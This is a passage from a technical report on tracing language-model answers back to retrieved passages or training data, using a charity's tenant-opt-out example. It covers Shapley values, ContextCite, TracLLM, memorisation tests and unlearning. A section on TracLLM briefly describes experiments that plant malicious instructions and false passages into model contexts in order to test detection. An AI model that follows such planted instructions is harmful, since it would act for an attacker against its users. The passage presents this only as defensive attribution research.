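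- The software saves the model's calculations for the text before the removed passage, which is the same in both runs. This roughly halves the work in theory, and made it about 1.6 times faster in practice.
- It removes whole paragraphs first, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most.
- It uses a smaller model from the same family to estimate the scores of the larger one. Scores from a model with 1 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.88 with those from a model with 70 billion, and a model with 8 billion reached 0.94.

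Together, AttriBoT's techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. The charity could score every answer this way. But because AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, it would still give all three tenants scores of approximately zero.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. To apply it here, imagine adding the notes to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order, and crediting each note with the change it makes when it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders. For the tenants:

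| Order of arrival | Note that completes the answer |
|---|---|
| Amina, Ben, Chloe | Amina |
| Amina, Chloe, Ben | Amina |
| Ben, Amina, Chloe | Amina |
| Chloe, Amina, Ben | Amina |
| Ben, Chloe, Amina | Chloe |
| Chloe, Ben, Amina | Ben |

Amina completes the answer in four of the six orders, so her value is 2/3. Ben and Chloe each do so once and get 1/6. With more notes, it is easier to count sets than orders:

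φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of notes that doesn't include note i, and v(S) is the probability of the answer when the context contains only the notes in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the notes in which exactly the notes in S come before i.

*MaxShapley* adopts four conditions for dividing credit among retrieved sources, and the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all four. The shares must add up to the total effect of all the notes. Interchangeable notes must get equal shares. A note that never makes a difference must get nothing. If the charity adds two measures of success together, each note's share for the combined measure must equal the sum of its shares for the two.

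A positive value means that a person's note helped produce the answer in at least one combination, so the charity could tell all three tenants that their data could contribute. But it would be wrong to tell Amina that two-thirds of the answer came from her, or that the answer depends on her, because if she opts out, the assistant still names Rook Properties, and Ben's and Chloe's values rise to 1/2 each. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a similar point with two AI models that give identical responses. Each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, although removing either one would lose nothing.

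Calculating exact values for n notes takes 2ⁿ runs, which is 8 for three notes and 1,024 for ten. The usual alternative is to estimate the values from a random sample of orders. This can miss the contribution of someone like Ben, whose note completes the answer in only one of the six possible orders. With five random orders, there is a 40% chance that this one never comes up and his estimated value is zero.

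### Fitting a formula to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate influence from a much smaller number of combinations:

1. The software makes random selections from the context, including each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each selection, it calculates the probability p of the original answer and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), which, unlike p, has no upper or lower limit.
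3. It fits a linear formula that predicts this number from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score.

The fitting method, Lasso, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 selections were enough, while leave-one-out would have needed 99 runs. ContextCite can also score a single sentence of the answer.

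Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using questions about Wikipedia articles and summaries of news stories. With 32 selections, it matched or beat leave-one-out and several methods that need less computation. When they hid a malicious instruction in the context and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time.

A linear formula can't express "Amina's note, or Ben's and Chloe's together". Suppose the charity fits one to all eight combinations of notes, with 1 for an answer that names Rook Properties and 0 for one that doesn't, and leaves out the Lasso penalty. The best fit is:

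0.75 × Amina + 0.25 × Ben + 0.25 × Chloe

The formula predicts a large drop, from 1.25 with all three notes to 0.5 without Amina's, but the assistant names the company in both cases. Adding the Lasso penalty would push Ben's and Chloe's weights to zero before Amina's, so a zero weight from ContextCite could just mean that another note was a simpler explanation.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found a similar effect in long visual documents. When the fact behind an answer appeared in only one place, ContextCite gave that passage an average rank of 2.7. When the fact also appeared elsewhere, the original passage's average rank fell to 13.0, and it received about a third of the score.

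### Searching long contexts

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for a fixed number of influential passages, K, without scoring every passage separately. It divides the context into at most 2K groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, and splits those in half. It repeats this until each group is a single passage, so the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages.

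TracLLM can score the groups with a modified Shapley value that averages only each group's largest contributions, for example the top fifth. Otherwise, a passage that matters only in certain combinations would get a low average. For the tenants, the top fifth of the six possible orders is a single order, so Amina, Ben and Chloe would each score 1. This is a better measure of whether a person's data could have contributed than the ordinary Shapley value, which is 1/6 for Ben.

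Wang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one test, they planted the same malicious instruction five times in a long document. In another, they added five false passages per question to a RAG system's document store. The table gives results from one dataset for each test. Precision is the share of the passages a method identified that had been planted.

| Method | Repeated instruction: precision | Time (seconds) | False passages: precision | Time (seconds) |
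|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 9 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Citations by the model | 0.22 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Shapley, sampled orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction left four others. Giving the model each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM with around a hundredth of the computation, because a single planted passage was generally enough to produce the wrong answer. Testing each passage alone would give Amina a high score and miss Ben and Chloe completely.

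The tests therefore favour methods that look for one decisive passage, and a malicious instruction is probably easier to find than a tenant's passing remark. Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds the responsible passages when the answer needs every passage in a set, or when any one of them is enough. The tenants' example mixes these two cases, so the proof doesn't cover it.

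### Attention and gradients

Methods that use a model's internals need only about one run. The simplest adds up the attention weights from the answer to each passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a charity would have to retest the method whenever it changed models.

Gradients measure how sensitive the answer's probability is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. They came last in both tests in the table, possibly because deleting a note is a large change, and its effect can be hard to predict from the effects of tiny ones.

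Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a charity that rents its model won't normally have. Even leave-one-out and ContextCite need probabilities that some providers don't reveal. Wang and colleagues adapted TracLLM to such models by comparing the wording of the new and original answers rather than their probabilities. These restrictions help explain why most of the experiments used open models with at most about 70 billion parameters. There is little published evidence on how well the methods work for the leading models of 2026.

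### Comparing citations with measured influence

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) try to measure the gap between the documents a model cites and those that influence its answer. Their system gives Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ten documents for each question and checks its citations against the documents that contain the evidence. It then removes one document at a time and regenerates the answer. The removed document's influence score is 0.8 times the change in the answer's words plus 0.2 times the change in its citations, with both measured from 0 to 1.

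The system answered 54% of 7,405 questions correctly, and its citations scored 72%. But Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removals for this run, because including them would have taken about 11 runs of the model per question. Their evidence about influence comes from one example, a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited the two right documents. However, one of those documents had a low influence score, while seven of the eight uncited documents had high scores.

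This is weak evidence for a gap. The system allowed only two citations, so eight documents had to go uncited. It counted a document as influential if its score was at least the median for that question, so about half the documents would normally qualify whatever the scores were. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any document changed nearly every word of the answer, and even the two documents below the threshold must have averaged over 0.8. A small model that rewrites its whole output whenever the context changes would produce the same pattern, whichever documents it relied on.

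Substitution experiments by Abbas and colleagues found that most claims drawn from the model's memory still carried citations. This is better evidence than ProvenAI's that a model can cite passages that didn't influence its answer. A convincing test using ProvenAI's approach would need to repeat the removals on many questions and compare the resulting changes in the answers with those that occur when the context stays the same in substance, such as when only the order of the documents changes.

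### When software shortens the context

Some RAG systems have a model summarise the retrieved passages to shorten the context. If the assistant then cites a summary, the citation leads to text that no tenant wrote.

Mody tested how accurate citations remain when the context is summarised, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 944 ambiguous factual questions. A summariser based on a method called RECOMP cut the context to about 8% of its original length. The citations had a precision of 0.86 when judged against the summaries, but only 0.12 when judged against the original text. The share of unsupported claims in the answers rose from 17% to 88%. For the comparison with the original text, software searched for source sentences that entailed each piece of summary.

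The summariser explains only part of the difference. Even without compression, precision was only 0.51. The search also considered just ten candidates for each piece of summary and accepted a source only if it entailed the whole piece alone. If a piece combined Ben's report with Chloe's, neither note would entail all of it, and the software would record no source for it. The same entailment model chose the sources and scored the citations, so its mistakes could affect both steps. A second model also showed a gap on a sample of 200 questions, but nobody has checked either model's judgements against people's.

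Selecting whole sentences instead of rewriting them largely avoided the problem. It reduced the context to about a quarter of its length and kept a precision of 0.49, close to the result without compression. Mody also tried grouping near-identical sentences, keeping one from each group and recording the sources of all of them. This gave a precision of 0.48 against the original text. The method would suit opt-outs well, because if Amina and another tenant made the same complaint in almost the same words, the record would include both, even though the model received only one sentence.

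A charity that needs summaries should therefore save a list of the notes used for each summary when the summary is created. Influence scores can't replace that list. ContextCite could show that a sentence in a summary influenced the answer, but the charity would still have to rerun the summariser without Amina's note to find out whether the note influenced that sentence.

### Scores for someone with many chunks

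People ask about their data as a whole, while most methods score individual passages. Adding up the scores of a person's passages often works, but it can fail when the passages repeat the same information. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the sum of its sentences' scores, but they tested this on Wikipedia paragraphs, which seldom repeat themselves. If Amina complained twice about Rook Properties and nobody else mentioned the company, each of her notes would get a leave-one-out score of zero because the other would still be there. The scores would add up to zero, even though removing both notes would remove the company from the answer.

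Shapley values never miss her in this way, but their sum depends on how the software cuts up her text. Suppose Ben's and Chloe's notes are also present:

| How the software stores Amina's complaint | Sum of Amina's chunks | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one chunk | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| In full in two overlapping chunks | 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Split across two chunks, both needed | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

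The tenants and what they said are the same in every row. An engineer who changed the chunk length could double Ben's score without knowing it.

It is better to treat each person as one player, adding or removing all their chunks together. Amina's value is then 2/3 in all three cases. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) takes this approach to dividing royalties for training data, with copyright owners as the players. Grouping chunks by person also requires less computation. If thirty chunks come from five people, there are only 32 combinations of people, and the charity can test them all.

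If the charity would delete a chunk about several people when any of them opted out, the software should also leave out that chunk whenever it leaves out any of those people. Another option is to give each person the score of their highest-scoring chunk. This is reasonable for finding answers to recheck, but it can't detect chunks that affect an answer only in combination.

### Can a low score show that data was not used?

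A low score can support a limited claim. If the charity removes all of Amina's chunks, repeats the search, reruns the model and gets the same answer, it can tell her that this answer would have been the same without her data. But the answer would also have been the same without Ben's data, or without Chloe's, so the charity shouldn't claim this proves it didn't use Amina's. A relevant passage can also score low because the model learned the same information in training (*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, 2026).

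Influence has no natural cutoff. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a passage as relevant if removing it at least doubled or halved the answer's probability. A note whose removal lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 would not count. Liu and colleagues used a statistical test to pick out unusually high scores. Such thresholds are sensible for finding the most important passages, which is the task most evaluations of attribution methods test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested how well scores predict the effects of removing random sets of passages, but a method can do well on that test on average and still misjudge the effect of one person's note.

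Randomness makes small effects hard to rule out. Suppose the assistant names Rook Properties in about half of its runs, and the charity wants to know whether Amina's note changes that by five percentage points. By the usual statistical standards, the charity would need about 1,600 runs with her note and 1,600 without. It can avoid most of these runs if it can read the model's probabilities directly.

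Setting the model to choose the most probable word each time removes most of the random variation, but can also hide influence. Faizan and Alharthi give an example in which removing a document lowers a word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. The model still chooses that word, so the text doesn't change even though the document affected the model. They warn that a label of "low influence" therefore doesn't prove that a document had no effect.

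With an agent, scores for the final context also miss any effect Amina's note had on the searches that filled it.

Testing every combination of people would give the most convincing evidence that someone's data had no influence. Suppose the context holds notes from Amina, Ben, Chloe, Grace and Hamid, and the charity can read the model's probabilities. It could run all 32 combinations and check whether adding Hamid's note about his deposit ever changed the probability of "Rook Properties". It should check the individual results as well as his Shapley value, which is an average and could be zero even if his note raised the probability in some combinations and lowered it in others.

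Adding any text usually shifts a model's probabilities slightly, so the charity would still have to decide how small a change to ignore. If it stated that limit, it could reasonably tell Hamid that his note made no meaningful difference to this answer, but it would have to repeat the test for the next one. If Hamid wants to know whether the model received his note, the charity should check its record of the context, because an attribution score doesn't show that.

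## What if the model learned the person's data in training?

Suppose a local newspaper once printed Amina's complaint, and the language model behind the charity's assistant was trained on the article. Amina opts out, and the charity deletes her note, leaving nothing from her in the document store. A caseworker then asks about Rook Properties, and the assistant replies that a tenant named Amina complained about ignored repairs, citing Ben's note. The answer came from the model's parametric memory, but the citation makes it seem to come from the store.

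Deleting chunks can't stop the model from using a person's data that it learned in training, because that data is in the weights. This use is also hard to detect because retrieved passages usually agree with what the model learned, so the answer reads the same whichever source the model used.

### How often models answer from memory

Abbas and colleagues got round this by putting false values, usually dates, into the passages. They used 800 factual questions with five retrieved passages each, and by default moved a date by 18 to 40 years. When the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages, so that answer counts as coming from memory. An answer that repeats the false date doesn't count, as when the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967 and the same model wrote 1967.

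Around a fifth of the answers gave neither the true value nor the false one, so the researchers left them out. The remaining answers gave these results:

| Model | Claims from memory | Rate | Rate before a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 18.7% |
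| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | not measured |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 22.3% |

Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more, although the rates for the middle sizes are too close to rank. Llama-3.1-8B had almost twice the rate of the Qwen model nearest in size, so a charity couldn't predict its own assistant's rate from size alone. Qwen2.5-7B had lower rates on two other sets of questions, 4.5% and 2.4%, but these are based on four and three cases.

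The last column shows a mistake that the researchers found in their own method. At first they changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage about the 2016 Summer Olympics might give the year as 2029 while its title still contained "2016". A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as memory. The researchers noticed the problem when human judges disagreed with the automatic labels. Between 31% and 95% of the cases first labelled as memory still had the true value in a title or in the question. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. Any similar test that leaves the true value in view will also overestimate how often models answer from memory.

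The corrected rates still depend on the set-up. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 5.4% when the prompt contained no worked examples and 12.6% when it contained four. The size of the change also matters, because a model may reject an absurd date simply because it is implausible. Abbas and colleagues suggest that their test measures resistance to contradiction more than where answers come from in general.

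For opt-outs, the rates may also understate how often remembered facts appear in answers. In 140 answers, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the false value but also gave the true one and warned that the source looked wrong. The test counted all of these as coming from the passages, which makes sense for measuring which source the model followed. But Amina would care whether the remembered fact appeared at all, and by that measure the count rises from 56 to 196 of 420. False passages prompted many of these warnings, so the count is a poor guide to normal use, but it does show that a model can follow its sources and still reveal what it remembers.

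### Why checking the citations doesn't help

Abbas and colleagues tested whether an entailment checker could pick out the claims that came from memory. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Perfect separation scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three other checkers did little better.

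The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it has written. This accounts for normal use, but not for their experiment, in which the altered passages contradicted every claim from memory. The cited passage contained the claimed value for 96.5% of the cited claims that Qwen2.5-7B took from the passages, but for none of its 35 claims from memory. Searching the cited passages for the year would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the checkers must have overlooked the wrong date.

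A better checker might notice it, but that still wouldn't help the charity, because nobody alters its notes. If the newspaper and Ben's note both report that Rook Properties ignored repairs, the note supports that claim no matter where the model learned it.

### Ten methods compared

Abbas and colleagues then ran ten methods on the same claims. Most are versions of techniques that other researchers designed to measure support or influence, so the comparison tests whether those techniques also reveal where a claim came from.

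| What the methods measure | Number of methods | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| How the context changes the model's prediction of the disputed word | 2 | 0.79 |
| How the context changes its prediction of the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| The effect of removing passages or keeping only some of them | 4 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim, or which source the model prefers | 2 | 0.51 and 0.46 |

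ContextCite, which the researchers ran separately on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51.

The best methods run the model with and without the passages and compare its predictions at the exact word in dispute. If the model would have written "1977" anyway, the passages change the prediction little. Measurements taken only with the passages present were useless, because the model is then confident whether it learned the fact in training or read it in the passages.

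This method measures whether the model can produce a value from memory, but the model may still have taken the value from the passages when it answered. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, and 13.2% of those came from memory. Of the 205 claims where it couldn't, 2.9% came from memory. Much of the method's success comes from separating these two groups. Within the group of 220, where the charity would most need help, the AUROC fell to 0.65.

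It also fell, from 0.76 to 0.67, when the software had to identify the suspect number in an answer itself. Because only a small minority of claims come from memory, even a fairly good ranking produces many false alarms. At best, 45 of every 100 flagged claims came from memory. Flags could still be worthwhile if missing a claim from memory were several times worse than a false alarm, which only requires a caseworker to check a source. But they are far too unreliable for telling Amina where a sentence about her came from.

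The researchers didn't test methods that read a model's internal activity as it writes, which might contain evidence that its predictions don't.

### Attribution scores after further training

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, by researchers at Aalto University in Finland, changes the model instead of the passages. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) three open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on one collection of cybersecurity texts and held back another. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context from six passages, three from each collection, and scored the passages with four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

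They used each score to guess whether the model had trained on the passage, reasoning that if removing a relevant passage made little difference, the model probably already knew its content. The best method guessed correctly for 52% of passages, compared with 50% for random guessing.

This result is weaker evidence against the methods than it appears. The correct label depended on whether a passage was in the training collection, not on whether the model answered that question from memory. A model can train on a passage and still take the answer from the copy in its prompt, as Qwen2.5-7B did for 191 of the 220 values it had learned. The researchers also added the conversion rule themselves, to methods that were not designed for this purpose.

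Their comparison of scores before and after fine-tuning is more useful. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM all tended to give passages lower scores once the model had learned the material. The passages' order of importance also changed, with agreement between the original and fine-tuned models ranging from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

The Aalto researchers regard this as a failure, because the passages contain the same evidence as before. But a lower score is right if the charity wants to know what would happen to the answer without Amina's note, since the model no longer needs the note. The charity would still be wrong to conclude from the low score that her information played no part.

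### What carries over to private individuals?

Both studies used public facts and models much smaller than today's leading systems. How well their findings apply to Amina depends on how her data might have reached the weights.

If a person's data came from the public web, the model may never have learned it. A film's release date appears on thousands of pages, while a complaint in a local newspaper might appear on one. The split Abbas and colleagues found, 13.2% against 2.9%, suggests that a model is much less likely to answer from memory when it has learned little about the person.

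If the charity fine-tuned the model on its own case notes, the Aalto experiment is a close parallel, even though it was about cybersecurity. The model would have learned private information directly, perhaps over several passes through the notes, which would also be in the document store. Attribution scores would be least reliable in this case, and the charity's own fine-tuning would be the cause.

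Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, measured which facts about named people a model holds. The test covered 200 people listed in Wikidata, a public database of facts: 100 who are prominent online and 100 who are not. It used five kinds of fact, namely occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. For each one, the method works like this:

1. Write the fact in 11 differently worded sentences, such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris".
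2. Make 100 alternatives to each sentence by replacing the true value with values that belong to other people.
3. Calculate how likely the model finds each sentence, and compare this with the same sentence about similar-looking, made-up names.
4. Count the fact as memorised in that wording if the true value comes first.

With the settings Staufer used, the score for a value v simplifies to:

score(v) = log p(sentence with the real name and v) − average of log p(sentence with a similar name and v)

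The subtraction is meant to remove guesses based on the name. Without it, a model could score well by assuming that someone called Giulia was born in Italy. The subtraction may not remove every such guess, because a scrambled first name no longer hints at gender or nationality as the real one does.

Llama 3.1 8B ranked the true value first 38.8% of the time for the well-known group and 22.4% for the lesser-known group, the highest rate of any model reported for the latter. Model size didn't reliably predict the results. For lesser-known people, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama reached 18.7%, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 6.9% and got no facts right for 46 of the 100 people.

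These averages are lower when a model recalls a fact in some wordings but not others. If one successful wording is enough, as it would be for someone trying to find out about Amina, Llama 3.1 8B held over 80% of the facts about the well-known group. Staufer suggests that this looser standard may be closer to the legal test, which is whether someone could obtain the data by reasonably likely means.

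Even the lesser-known people in the test had Wikidata entries, so it included nobody like Amina. The charity could adapt the method by testing "Amina complained about Rook Properties" against the same sentence with 100 other landlords. It would need access to the model's probabilities. It would also have to know the fact already, because the method can only check whether a model has learned a particular fact, not list everything it has learned about someone.

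If a retrieved note from Ben mentions Amina's name and street, it could also make the model more likely to reproduce details from the newspaper article. The evidence on this conflicts. Staufer cites earlier work by Nakka and colleagues in which including true details about a person made it easier to extract more. But Staufer found the opposite when adding up to four facts before each sentence. The charity would therefore have to test its assistant with realistic notes in the context as well as with questions alone.

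### Tracing an answer back to the training data

If the assistant does repeat Amina's complaint from memory, someone might want to find the document it came from. Influence functions estimate how the probability of an answer would change if training had given one document slightly more weight:

influence of document z on answer a ≈ ∇log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

Each ∇log p is a gradient, a list with one number per model weight, that shows how to adjust the weights to make a text more likely. H describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. The score is high when learning the document changes the weights in a way that also makes the answer more likely.

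For a model with billions of weights, H would be a table with billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2023, a team at Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Calculating a gradient for every training document would have taken too much computation, so they searched only part of the data.

Like removing one note at a time, influence functions can also miss the influence of information that appears in several sources. If three newspapers printed Amina's complaint, each article could score low because the model would have learned the same thing from the other two.

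*AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a 2025 position paper from the privacy-technology non-profit OpenMined, attributes the difficulty of tracing data to addition. Training adds together small changes from vast numbers of documents, and a sum doesn't reveal its parts, since 7 could be 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. This explains well why nobody can read a list of contributors off the finished weights. But the paper goes too far when it describes influence functions as trying to recover information that addition has destroyed. A developer who kept the documents can recalculate each document's gradient. The obstacles are the computation required and the quality of the approximations.

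Text matching takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data of the institute's OLMo models and shows the matching documents within seconds. It depends on the institute publishing its training data, which is unusual. A match shows that the words were in the data, though the model could have learned the fact elsewhere. If the model paraphrases the article, OLMoTrace may not find a match.

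For an opt-out, searching the training data for Amina's name would be simpler than starting from an answer. The charity can do neither if it rents a model whose developer keeps the data private. Outsiders can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether it trained on a particular text. But Staufer cites studies in which membership inference on language models barely beat random guessing, especially for short texts.

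### Removing a person from trained weights

Researchers call the removal of training data from a model machine unlearning. The only exact method is to train the model again without the data. Staufer describes several cheaper approximations:

- training the model further so that it becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text;
- training a new model to imitate the old one on everything except that text;
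- finding and changing the parts of the network that seem to recall a particular fact;
- adding small modules that absorb the unwanted knowledge, then taking them out.

All of these need a list of what to remove, which the developer may not have. If the list contains only the newspaper article, the complaint may remain in the model because it also learned from a forum post. Approximate methods also don't guarantee removal, and attackers can often recover the information through further training or carefully designed prompts. Knowledge about one person is also hard to separate from other knowledge, so removing Amina's complaint about Rook Properties might also remove what the model learned about the company from someone else. The model would then fail the never-stored comparison because it had lost too much.

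Search engines can handle removal requests much more easily than AI developers can, because removing a link doesn't change anything else. Google has received an average of 47,000 requests a month to delist web addresses, according to a study that Staufer cites. A developer who received even a fraction of that number couldn't retrain a large model for each request.

Given these limits, the CNIL's 2026 guidance accepts output filters as an alternative to periodic retraining. A filter can stop the assistant from repeating Amina's complaint, but the information stays in the weights.

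Retraining takes less computation if the developer divides the training data into parts in advance and trains a separate component on each, because a deletion then affects only one component. Several recent designs develop this idea or avoid training on the sensitive data at all.

### SILO: keep the data out of the weights

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on out-of-copyright or permissively licensed text. They put other material, including books, news and emails, in a separate datastore that the model uses only when running.

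They tried two ways of using the datastore. One retrieves a passage and places it in the context, as in RAG. The other, kNN-LM, works one token at a time. For every token in the datastore, it saves a list of numbers representing the text just before that token. When the model is about to write the next token, the software finds the places in the datastore where the preceding text was most similar, and the tokens that came next in those places get votes. Closer matches get more weight. The software then blends the votes with the model's own prediction:

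P(next token) = λ × P(model) + (1 − λ) × P(votes)

Because the votes add up, the software can calculate each person's share of a prediction. Suppose λ is 0.5, the model gives "Rook" a probability of 0.02, and the votes give it 0.8. The blended probability is 0.41. If half of the votes for "Rook" come from Amina's note, her note supplies 0.20 of the 0.41. This calculation is much closer to database provenance than anything available for an ordinary model's weights. It still doesn't show what the model would predict without her note, since the next-closest matches would take its place. The list of contributors can also be very long. In one set of tests, Min and colleagues used between 1,024 and 8,192 matches for every prediction.

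The evaluation used perplexity to measure how well the system predicted new text. A perplexity of 12 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The baseline was Pythia, a model of similar size trained on a broad mixture of text, some of it copyrighted.

| Text | SILO's weights alone | With a passage in the context | With kNN-LM | Pythia |
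|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight types | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |

On average, kNN-LM closed about 90% of the gap with Pythia. It outperformed Pythia on emails and clinical notes, which are the closest of the eight collections to a charity's case files. However, each datastore held text from the same collection as the test, which made a close match more likely.

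To simulate an opt-out, the researchers tested how well SILO predicted each Harry Potter book when the other six were in the datastore. Average perplexity was 12.9 with those six books and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 the model scored using its weights alone. The remaining difference came from other authors' books. Apart from a few settings chosen in advance, a system with the books removed is the same as one that never had them, so this design comes close to passing the never-stored comparison automatically.

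Using a datastore slows the model down. On Wikipedia text, the model processed 1,829 tokens a second with its weights alone, 420 when it also retrieved passages from a datastore of about 1.2 billion tokens, and 27 when it used kNN-LM with a datastore of about a billion tokens. Slow storage on the test machine exaggerated the difference, but checking a billion entries before writing each token will always take extra work.

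SILO's weights aren't free of personal data either. Min and colleagues chose the training text for its copyright status and say they didn't filter out personal information. The text includes millions of court decisions and years of online discussion. If Amina had taken Rook Properties to court, the judgment could be in the public domain, and SILO's weights could contain her name.

### FlexOlmo: a removable part for each dataset

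*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trains on restricted data but keeps each owner's contribution in a separate part of the network. It uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token.

Each data owner starts with the same model, trained on public data. They copy its experts and train the copy on their own data, while the public expert and the rest of the network stay fixed. This trains the new expert to work with the public one, and therefore with other experts trained in the same way. The owner also trains a row of numbers that determines when the router uses the new expert. To combine the experts, the developer puts them side by side and stacks the rows. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes their expert and row, with no further training.

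The full version of FlexOlmo has a public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Its average benchmark score was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best existing way of merging separately trained models. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a conventional model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

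An optional final step weakens the guarantee slightly. To improve the router, owners can pick public documents that resemble their private data, and the developer uses these to adjust every row. If an owner later leaves, the remaining rows still reflect the documents that owner picked. For a clean removal, the developer could skip this step, which would lower the average score from 52.4 to 51.3, or repeat it after each departure.

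Owners have to train their own experts, which in the experiments meant training each one on 50 billion tokens. The combined model also takes more computation to run. A version with three active experts needed about 2.5 times as much as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters.

Removable experts can also leak data while they are in use. Shi and colleagues had models continue the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, ten times each. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a model trained on the collection in the ordinary way and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. For a model not trained on the collection, the rate was 0.1%, because some openings have an obvious continuation. For private data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy, a technique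 that limits how much any one contribution can affect the result.

### Attribution-based control

OpenMined wants to go further than opting out. Under what it calls attribution-based control, data owners could choose which predictions their data supports, and users could choose which sources an answer draws on. People could then consent to specific uses of their data. For example, Amina could let her note be used to answer other tenants' questions about repairs, but not a question about landlords' finances.

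The proposal is to put patterns that occur almost everywhere, such as grammar, in a model's shared weights, and to keep facts from particular sources in separate parts of the model or in databases that the data's owners run themselves. Differential privacy would separate the two kinds of knowledge, because it suppresses anything that depends on a few contributors. Encryption and secure hardware would enforce the owners' choices, so nobody would have to trust the company operating the model.

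The position paper lists three assumptions that still need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, divide the source-specific part by owner, and recombine the parts efficiently. Trask and Strahm are much more confident in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*. They call the approach "an achievable present reality" and propose a US government programme to assemble the components, including FlexOlmo, RAG and encrypted computation. But they also say that nobody has yet put these together, so the position paper's caution seems right.

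Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it appears. Both publications cite RETRO, a retrieval model that matched GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. But as Min and colleagues note, earlier retrieval models generally used the same data to train the weights and to fill the datastore. Deleting a document from the datastore therefore doesn't remove what the model learned from it in training. Trask and Strahm also liken the running cost of their privacy technologies to that of ordinary web encryption. This is plausible for secure hardware, but computing directly on encrypted data is usually many times slower.

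### From data owners to individual people

These designs mostly treat an organisation or a collection as the owner. If the charity contributed an expert to FlexOlmo, it could withdraw the whole expert, but Amina couldn't withdraw just her notes. To remove them, the charity would have to retrain the expert without them, or withdraw it and lose what every other tenant had contributed.

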